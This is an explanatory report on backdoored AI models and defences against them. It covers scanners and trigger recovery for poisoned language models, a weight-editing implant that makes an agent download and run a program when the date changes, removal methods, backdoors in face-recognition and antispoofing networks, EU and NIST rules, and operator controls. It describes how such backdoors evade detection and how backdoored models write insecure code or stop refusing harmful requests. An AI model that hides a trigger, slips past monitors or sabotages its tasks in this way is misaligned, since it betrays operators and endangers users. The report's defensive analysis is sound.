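The scanner's 88% detection rate comes from a narrow test, since all 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence. Half of the examples in their fine-tuning set were poisoned, which gave the models plenty of poisoned text to memorise. An attacker who plants 250 documents among billions of words might leave much less of it for the scanner to extract.

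Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but this is true only of the search for candidate triggers. The last step has to recognise bad behaviour. For a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, it checks whether the candidate makes the model give similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. For one that produces insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws and raises an alarm if the candidate more than doubles their rate. A backdoor that made a model recommend a certain supplier would probably need a different check.

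The method is also designed for fixed triggers. A writing style, such as those Wei and colleagues tested, has no single string that would recur in the leaked examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave such triggers outside their study. They also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would make partial guesses less useful. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can only use a model through an online service can't scan it.

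### Finding the trigger when the aim is known

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models for a 2026 benchmark. They argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish reliably changes the output. The scanner's results show that their claim doesn't hold for a backdoor that always produces the same sentence, which a defender can notice without knowing the attacker's aim. The argument is more convincing when that aim is subtler.

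The trigger was hard to find even when the researchers knew what the backdoor was meant to do. Many of the backdoors were meant to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added thousands of words to such requests, one at a time, the trigger often ranked among the most effective, but many other words also worked because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. Two methods that gradually adjust text until the model complies found many jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

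The best method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It measured how sharply each word disrupted the weights the model uses to refuse, on the theory that a planted trigger interferes with refusal differently from an ordinary jailbreak. This figure can't be compared with the 88% for Microsoft's scanner, because a scanner can correctly flag a model without recovering the exact trigger.

A buyer could also take the general damage as a warning. The backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points from those of models fine-tuned on clean data. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their models. They also consider these backdoors unrealistically crude, so a careful attacker would leave fewer such signs.

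The largest organised effort to build detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams built detectors using models labelled as clean or poisoned, and NIST tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The two main approaches were to look for statistical differences between the weights of clean and poisoned models (weight analysis) and to search for an input that makes the model misbehave (trigger inversion).

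Weight analysis is more practical in a competition than for a company checking one downloaded model, because the company rarely has hundreds of similar models already labeled as clean or backdoored to compare it with. TrojAI also encountered natural backdoors like those Tao and colleagues found. These are real weaknesses, but detecting one isn't evidence that someone attacked the model.

### Triggers that use a model's normal parts

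Many detectors look for unusual activity inside a model. Their success depends on whether a backdoor uses its own circuits or ones the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pre-training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German.

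The researchers ran each model on a fake trigger of the same length, then replaced the activity of one attention head (a small unit of the attention mechanism) with its average activity on the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They found the heads that normally control the output language by applying the same technique to French and English passages without any trigger.

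They then compared the ten most important heads on each list. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten appeared on both lists, whereas chance would usually produce no overlap. The models detected the trigger in the first quarter of their layers, then passed the information to components they also used for ordinary French or German. A detector that looks only for abnormal components could therefore miss this kind of backdoor.

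A model presumably uses the parts that handle French whenever it writes French, so the result may be weaker evidence about other kinds of harm. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. The refusal results from Hughes and colleagues fit the idea that they do, though. They measured the internal signal associated with refusing requests and found too little difference between clean and backdoored models to use for detection.

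This doesn't contradict the attention pattern that Microsoft's scanner looks for. A model could process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt and still produce the attacker's output with the same components it uses for ordinary output. The backdoors in the two studies also came from different stages of training, fine-tuning and pre-training.

### Why the original weights matter

An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave even less to find. In November 2026, Microsoft published Lazarus, a technique for doing this with fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that the model rarely uses these dormant neurons. Once edited, they detect the trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date was enough to make an agent download and run a program.

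The first step of Microsoft's scanner would probably fail on Lazarus, which involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Ordinary safety tests also showed nothing unusual. The attacker has to change the stored weights, for instance through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so a model that a company trained itself is also at risk. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

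Advanced AI agents could spot the altered neurons when the researchers asked them to audit the weights, but reliable detection required a comparison with the original model. If nobody is supposed to have changed the model, comparing hashes is enough. If the company has fine-tuned it, the hash will be different anyway, so someone has to compare the weights. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while an implant of this kind makes large changes to a few. Microsoft recommends comparing the model with the original before deployment and after every update.

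Like a hash check, the comparison can't find a backdoor that was already in the original. An attacker who plants one through poisoned fine-tuning may also change the weights as broadly as an honest developer would. The comparison is a good defence against tampering on the way from the developer to the user, but someone who downloads a model from an unknown account often has no trustworthy original to compare it with.

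### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

If detection is unreliable, a company might instead try to remove possible backdoors from every outside model. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested pruning, an early method that removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may be using them. Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face recognition network, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs, with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. However, an attacker who expects pruning can design the backdoor to survive it, according to the same paper.

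Lazarus also uses neurons that are normally inactive, so pruning might remove it. However, many neurons in a large language model matter only for rare subjects, and pruning all the inactive ones could damage the model.

Hubinger and colleagues found that ordinary safety training often leaves backdoors in place. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with the same aim as the suspected one but a known trigger, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. This can weaken the unknown backdoor too, because backdoors with the same aim change the model's internal activity in similar ways. For different types of trigger, the similarity between these changes was 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle and later layers, on a scale where 1 means they have the same direction.

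The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor that stops it from refusing harmful requests. BEEAR is an earlier removal method.

| Trigger | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Writing style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

In reaching 8%, BEEAR lowered the model's average helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor slightly raised the Llama score. When applied to an already trained Mistral model, it lowered the score of 4.6 by about half a point, which a user might notice.

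These results are impressive, especially for writing styles, which Microsoft's scanner was not designed to find. But the defender has to guess the attacker's aim. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users, removing it did not reliably remove another backdoor that stopped refusals. A company could plant and remove several dummies with different aims, though this would cost more and might damage the model more. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the backdoor to work differently inside the model.

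A low attack success rate after cleaning is reassuring only if someone measured it with the real trigger. The researchers could do this because they had planted the backdoor. A company that cleans a suspect model doesn't have that measurement, so it won't know whether the cleaning worked or whether the model had a backdoor at all.

### Defending a face extractor during training

Whoever trains a face extractor can look for poisoned data during training with Early Identity Pruning, a defence by Le Roux and colleagues. An extractor usually learns a poisoned identity faster than a real person, probably because a simple patch is easier to learn than the details of a face. Early in training, after every 500 batches of pictures, the defence therefore deletes the identity that the extractor recognises best, until it has deleted ten.

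In tests on five types of extractor, this removed the poisoned identity early enough for further training to erase the network's response to the trigger. The attack success rate was zero after 3,000 batches, and the finished extractors were about as accurate as normally trained ones. The defence also removed nine innocent identities, a very small loss from a dataset of about 86,000 people. Implementations should follow the written description, because the published pseudocode selects the identity with the lowest accuracy and would delete the wrong people.

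The test used a single poisoned identity. An attacker who spread the trigger over 50 identities might get 40 of them past the method, although the network would then have fewer pictures of each from which to learn the trigger. A trigger that is harder to learn than a patch might also escape detection. The method may not work for fine-tuning, because the network already recognises many of the real people at the start, so the poisoned identity no longer stands out as the first one learned. A company that buys a finished extractor can't use the method.

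### Checking a finished face model

Unnervik and colleagues proposed model pairing, in which an operator runs a second extractor beside the finished one. The system translates an embedding from one extractor into the other's embedding space and checks whether it matches the other's embedding of the same face. A trigger that affects only one extractor should cause a mismatch. The method worked against one-to-one attacks. Le Roux and colleagues expect it to work against all-to-one attacks too, but they didn't test this.

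Pairing face extractors requires running several networks at once, at least one of which must be known to be clean, and this adds computation and delay to every login. The operator could simply use the trusted extractor alone, so pairing makes most sense if the untrusted one is clearly more accurate. Pairing might also miss an insider who enrols wearing a specially computed mask, since one such mask can fool several extractors.

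Another option is to work out what the trigger looks like. Raj and colleagues first calculate a small change that makes a network identify almost any face as one particular person. The result is usually a coloured smudge that nobody could wear, so they search pictures of hats, sunglasses, masks, false moustaches and bow ties for the objects that most resemble it. They then paste these onto clean faces to see which ones have the same effect.

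They tried this on 50 networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. An object of the right type and colour was among the top five suggestions 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a method that tried every object in many positions. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the rates fell to 68% and 38%. For triggers that combined two objects, their method identified the right pair only 20% of the time. Its suggestions still set off the backdoor in 89% of pictures on average, so an operator would have learned that something was wrong.

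The method was much worse at deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all. Raj and colleagues tested it on ten clean and ten poisoned networks, and report that it caught 94% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones. Testing ten networks once each can't produce a rate of 94%, and with so few clean networks, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The researchers suggest that the false alarms were accidental triggers in the clean networks. That may be right, but a buyer who rejected every flagged model would turn away many honest suppliers.

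All these networks were classifiers, and the method searches for a trigger for each person on a classifier's fixed list. For an extractor that compares embeddings, an operator could instead look for an object that brings the embeddings of strangers close together, but this would be a new method and would need testing.

### Checking each picture

The remaining option is to look for triggers in the pictures rather than in the model. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) showed each picture to five commercial AI models that can describe images, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and asked them about odd patches, make-up, accessories and other signs of editing. They counted a picture as poisoned if at least three of the five models reported something suspicious.

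In two sets of 100 face pictures, the vote among five models caught all 27 poisoned ones. It also wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures in one set (5.6%) and 1 of 83 in the other (1.2%). With only 27 poisoned pictures, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. It isn't clear that voting was worthwhile, since one of the models, GPT-4.1, made no mistakes on either set by itself. Newer models may do better than these five.

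Checking a training set this way would be expensive. For the 5.8 million pictures that Le Roux and colleagues used, the five models would have to answer 29 million questions in total. At the two false alarm rates, roughly 70,000 to 320,000 clean pictures would have to be thrown out or reviewed. If the check ran at login, every user would have to wait for the models' answers, and the operator would be sending pictures of users' faces to several outside companies. Wahida and colleagues acknowledge the delays and the privacy problem.

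The questions were mostly about signs of digital editing, so they are more useful for checking a dataset for poisoned images than for checking people at an entrance camera. Real sunglasses on a real face show no such signs. A system could reject all sunglasses without using five AI models.

Wahida and colleagues also propose repairing flagged pictures instead of rejecting them, and report success in every case. Their method repeatedly makes small changes to a picture until a classifier trained only on clean pictures gives the right answer, so it needs the right answer in advance. Someone preparing a dataset may have the correct names, but a login system has yet to identify the person in front of the camera. An operator who already had a clean classifier could use it for the face check.

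## What standards and certification require, and what operators can do

No law or public certification scheme appears to require testing a model for a trained backdoor. From December 2027, the EU will require some companies to protect their AI systems against poisoned data and models, but most face logins fall outside these rules. Operators therefore depend mainly on their own controls.

### The EU's AI Act

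The most specific legal duty is in Article 15 of the AI Act, on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components used in training, so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for a high-risk use would have to consider whether someone had altered it.

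Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs. This should cover a malicious chat template like timdedid's, although the article doesn't mention chat templates.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no test or pass mark, but directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Until better standards exist, a company that has never searched for a trigger could probably argue that access controls and records of where its data came from are enough.

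Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed its duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A high-risk system put on the market before the date that applies to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but one meant for use by public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

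The bigger gap is that the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems from the high-risk class for biometrics if they only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Examples include unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank account and scanning faces at the entrance to a power plant. The power plant scanner stays excluded even if it compares each face with everyone allowed to enter. A border gate that compares a traveller with their passport is also excluded, but becomes high-risk if it searches a criminal database at the same time.

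The Commission reasons that these checks are likely to have only a minor effect on fundamental rights compared with cameras that identify many people without their active involvement. That makes sense for surveillance, but it leaves out what happens if a check lets in the wrong person. The door terminals in which Kaspersky found flaws were of a type that customers use in chemical and nuclear plants.

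Many text models will fall outside Article 15 too. The European Commission lists a content moderation tool as not high-risk under the biometrics heading, so a toxicity filter would be high-risk only if it fell under another heading. Even in a listed area such as public benefits, a system may be exempt if it only does preparatory work. The draft guidelines give the example of a system that finds the relevant legal provisions for an official. A system that recommends a decision would not be exempt. The provider assesses whether its own system is exempt, although the authorities can challenge that assessment.

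### What NIST recommends and requires

NIST's 2025 taxonomy discusses backdoors in much more detail than the AI Act but creates no duties. Vassilev and colleagues wrote it to give other standards and practice guides a common language. It suggests protecting training data against poisoning with access controls, checks on the data, and records that show where the data came from and that nobody has changed it.

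Some of the defences it lists come with a mathematical guarantee. One type splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. An added example can influence only the model trained on its part. In an invented example, 101 models vote on a comment and 80 classify it as abusive. An attacker would have to change 30 votes to reverse the result, so adding 29 poisoned examples could not reverse it. The company has to train all 101 models, each on about 1% of the data. An attack with 250 poisoned documents would far exceed the guarantee in this example.

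NIST acknowledges that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and it calls for more research. A company that followed NIST's taxonomy closely would therefore still have no established way to check a large language model for backdoors.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* set requirements for US federal agencies, and other organisations can adopt them. The Kantara Initiative, which runs a certification programme for the guidelines, has published criteria for the latest version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. That version of the guidelines adds requirements on detecting camera injection.

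When a face check unlocks an authenticator such as a phone, NIST requires a limit on consecutive failed attempts. The phone must also erase the picture, and any data derived from it, immediately after use. Erasure protects users if someone later breaks into the phone, but it destroys the pictures an investigator would need to look for a trigger. None of these requirements concerns how the supplier trained the face model.

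### What face certification measures

Certification schemes and public evaluations measure three kinds of failure: matching errors, presentation attacks and camera injection. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the rules of an industry certification programme, cover the first two by setting criteria for how often a product rejects the right person, accepts the wrong person or accepts a presentation attack.

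The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a large public test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which 16 systems matched selfies to identity documents. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* lists 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some systems struggled with the early step of cropping the face from the document.

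The main standard for presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. A laboratory presents photos, screens or masks to the product and counts how often the product mistakes them for a live person. DHS tested 18 liveness checks, and the best let through none of the attacks (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*). The rest varied widely, and liveness detection as a whole did far worse than face matching (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*).

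Such tests can expose a bad product. In an earlier DHS round, one liveness check failed on 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median was 2% (Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*). Error rates also varied significantly between phones, so a company should look for results on the phones its customers use.

Tests of camera injection are newer. The European specification for them is CEN/TS 18099, which iProov (2025), a seller of face checks, recommends as independent evidence that a product meets NIST's requirements. A product from Idemia Public Security blocked every injection attack in an October 2026 test by the laboratory BixeLab, according to *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026). *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that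 DHS has added deepfake detection to its second rally and plans to publish results with suppliers' names in the third.

### Why a backdoored product could pass

None of these evaluations is designed to find a trained backdoor. Matching and liveness tests use ordinary faces and spoofs, and injection tests check whether false images can get into the software, which shows little about how its models respond to a trigger.

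Le Roux and colleagues trained one clean version of the antispoofing network AENet and four versions with different backdoors. On ordinary pictures, the clean version had an error rate of 2.8%, measured at the threshold where it wrongly accepted spoofs as often as it wrongly rejected live faces. The backdoored versions had error rates of 2.0% to 3.4%. Three of the four did better than the clean one, so a buyer who chose the version with the lowest error rate would have chosen a backdoored one. All four accepted at least 99.9% of spoofs that carried the trigger.

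A pass is still useful because it shows that the tested version made few errors on the kinds of faces and attacks in the test, which include the methods that most fraudsters use. It doesn't cover other inputs, and it may not apply to the installed product if the supplier has changed a model since the test. A certification scheme could help customers detect such changes with little effort by publishing the hash of each network it tested, which customers could compare with the hash of their own copy.

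In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, a public comment on a draft of NIST's guidelines, Bringer (2024) argued that the usual presentation attack tests miss vulnerabilities in the best products. Bringer preferred security evaluations, in which the evaluator actively looks for weaknesses. Such an evaluator could examine a supplier's training records, or have pairs of strangers try the same hats, stickers and glasses. These checks might catch a careless attacker but would probably miss an unusual trigger.

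### Controls for text models

An operator can check a model before deployment and limit what it can do afterwards.

| Control | What it blocks | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record each model's origin and accept only signed files | Lookalike accounts and changes after release | A list of approved models and a check at every update | A backdoor from whoever signed the file |
| Review the chat template | Hidden instructions in the template | Someone who can read templates, for every new version | Backdoors in the weights |
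| Compare the weights with the original | Small edits to a known model | A trusted original and the computing to compare them | Backdoors in the original or from broad retraining |
| Limit the agent's tools | Actions that need the missing tools | A less useful agent | Misuse of the remaining tools, and harmful text |
| Run the agent in isolation, with few outside connections | Damage to the main computer, and contact with the attacker's server | Setup, and a list of allowed sites to maintain | Data inside the isolated system, and leaks through allowed sites |
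| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Obviously harmful commands and payments | Staff time and delays | Actions that look normal or need no approval |

A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would have stopped anyone from mistaking PoisonGPT for EleutherAI's own model, because Mithril could not have produced EleutherAI's signature. But timdedid could have signed its malicious models with its own key, and the signatures would have been valid. The list of approved signers therefore matters more than the signature, and a company that approves every account on a platform gains very little from checking signatures.

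Reviewing templates probably offers more protection for the effort than the other controls, because templates are short and readable, and the malicious language models that Malspark found relied on them. A company that keeps its own reviewed copy is also safe from later changes like Mir2k's.

Comparing the weights is more work, but it can expose a small edit like Microsoft's Lazarus, which a template review would miss.

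Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends limited permissions, isolation, human approval and restricted internet access for agents. Hu and colleagues also recommend the first three.

Human approval works only if requests are rare enough for people to take them seriously. If an agent asked 200 times a day and each request took 30 seconds to check, the reviewer would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on this and would probably soon approve requests without reading them. A coding agent runs commands constantly, so isolation is more practical for most of its work. The operator can then require human approval only when code leaves the isolated system.

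A toxicity filter has no tools to restrict, and its wrong answers are themselves the harm. Its operator could run a second filter from another developer on a sample of comments and have a person review those on which the two disagree. This costs more and misses any comment outside the sample, but an attacker would have to fool both filters to stay hidden. The operator of a coding assistant like DeepSeek-R1 could similarly check all its code for security flaws, whoever the code is for.

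### Controls for face checks

| Control | What it blocks | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise enrolment | An insider who enrols with a trigger or a computed mask | Staff time, and no enrolment from home | Attacks on people who enrolled normally |
| Refuse unusual objects at enrolment and login | Most worn or held triggers | Delays, and exceptions for medical or religious items | Ordinary glasses, and backdoors that respond to a particular face |
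| Buy models from separate suppliers | One supplier's control over every stage | More contracts and more testing | A single bad network that is enough by itself |
| Limit automatic updates of stored faces | Gradual replacement of a victim's face | More failed logins and repeat enrolments as people change | Attacks on the models |
| Require a second factor | Strangers who have only the trigger | Cards or security keys, and replacements for lost ones | An insider who lends the second factor, or a thief who steals it |

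Supervised enrolment is the strongest of these measures against the all-to-one attack, which needs an insider's enrolment record to contain the trigger. The supervisor has to know what to look for, and someone should check the stored picture as well as the person. Supervised enrolment doesn't help if the antispoofer has a backdoor and the attacker holds up a photo of an employee who enrolled normally. The operator needs a second factor or someone watching the camera to guard against that attack.

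Buying the detector, antispoofer and extractor from separate suppliers doesn't clearly make the system safer. If each supplier has an independent 1% chance of delivering a backdoored network, a company that uses three suppliers has about a 3% chance of getting at least one, compared with 1% if it buys everything from one supplier. Using separate suppliers does prevent a single dishonest supplier from making all three networks respond to the same trigger, but Le Roux and colleagues found that one backdoored network could be enough to compromise the system.

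Operators would gain more by using two suppliers for the same job and admitting people only if both extractors match them. A backdoor in one extractor would then not be enough to let an attacker in, although a computed mask might still fool both. If each extractor wrongly rejects 3% of employees, the pair could reject up to 6%. The operator would also have to confirm that the two products contain different models, since 81 of the Android apps in the 2020 survey contained the same liveness model.

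A second factor blocks a stranger who has only the trigger, which makes it useful against more kinds of backdoor than any other control in the table. An insider in an all-to-one attack can still lend an accomplice their card, but the attack loses much of its appeal because the insider can no longer admit any number of people at once without handing anything over. If the second factor is a phone unlocked by the face check, a thief who has the phone only has to get past the face check.

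Limits on failed attempts help less than they seem to, because even an unreliable trigger may work within a few tries. These limits are more useful if repeated failures also alert a guard.

### Whether these controls are enough

The documented attacks are good evidence that these controls are enough for now. Using a reviewed template would have stopped the hidden instructions from both Mir2k and timdedid, and the known attacks on face checks did not alter the models. Ordinary security measures, such as updates and a second factor, address many of those attacks. An operator doesn't have to prove that a model has no backdoor if the model can't do much damage. For example, an email assistant that can only draft replies for a person to send is fairly safe even if it has a backdoor.

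The main argument against relying on several controls is that they can all fail together. If three independent checks each caught 90% of backdoored models, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But if the original developer planted the backdoor, the signature is valid, the hash matches and the weights are identical to the original, so three checks give no more protection than one. Pogorelec quotes the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

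Limits on permissions don't have this weakness, but a backdoor can also do harm within the model's intended task. A model needs no special permission to write code with a subtle flaw or to leave a warning out of a summary. An operator can catch some of this by checking the output, though checking everything would remove much of the reason for using a model.

The controls are probably adequate for a company that gets an open-weight model directly from a well-known developer and gives its agent few permissions. They are also fairly good for an office with supervised enrolment, a guard and staff cards.

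A bank that enrols customers through their phones is in a much weaker position. It usually can't inspect its supplier's models or supervise enrolment, the customer controls the camera, and the second factor is often the same phone. The draft EU guidelines would also leave its face login outside the high-risk class. The bank can still ask who trained each network and on what data, require the supplier to report every model change, and run its own trial with ordinary accessories. Its most reliable protection is to limit what a face login alone allows, for instance by requiring a separate security key before anyone can add a new payee or send a large transfer.
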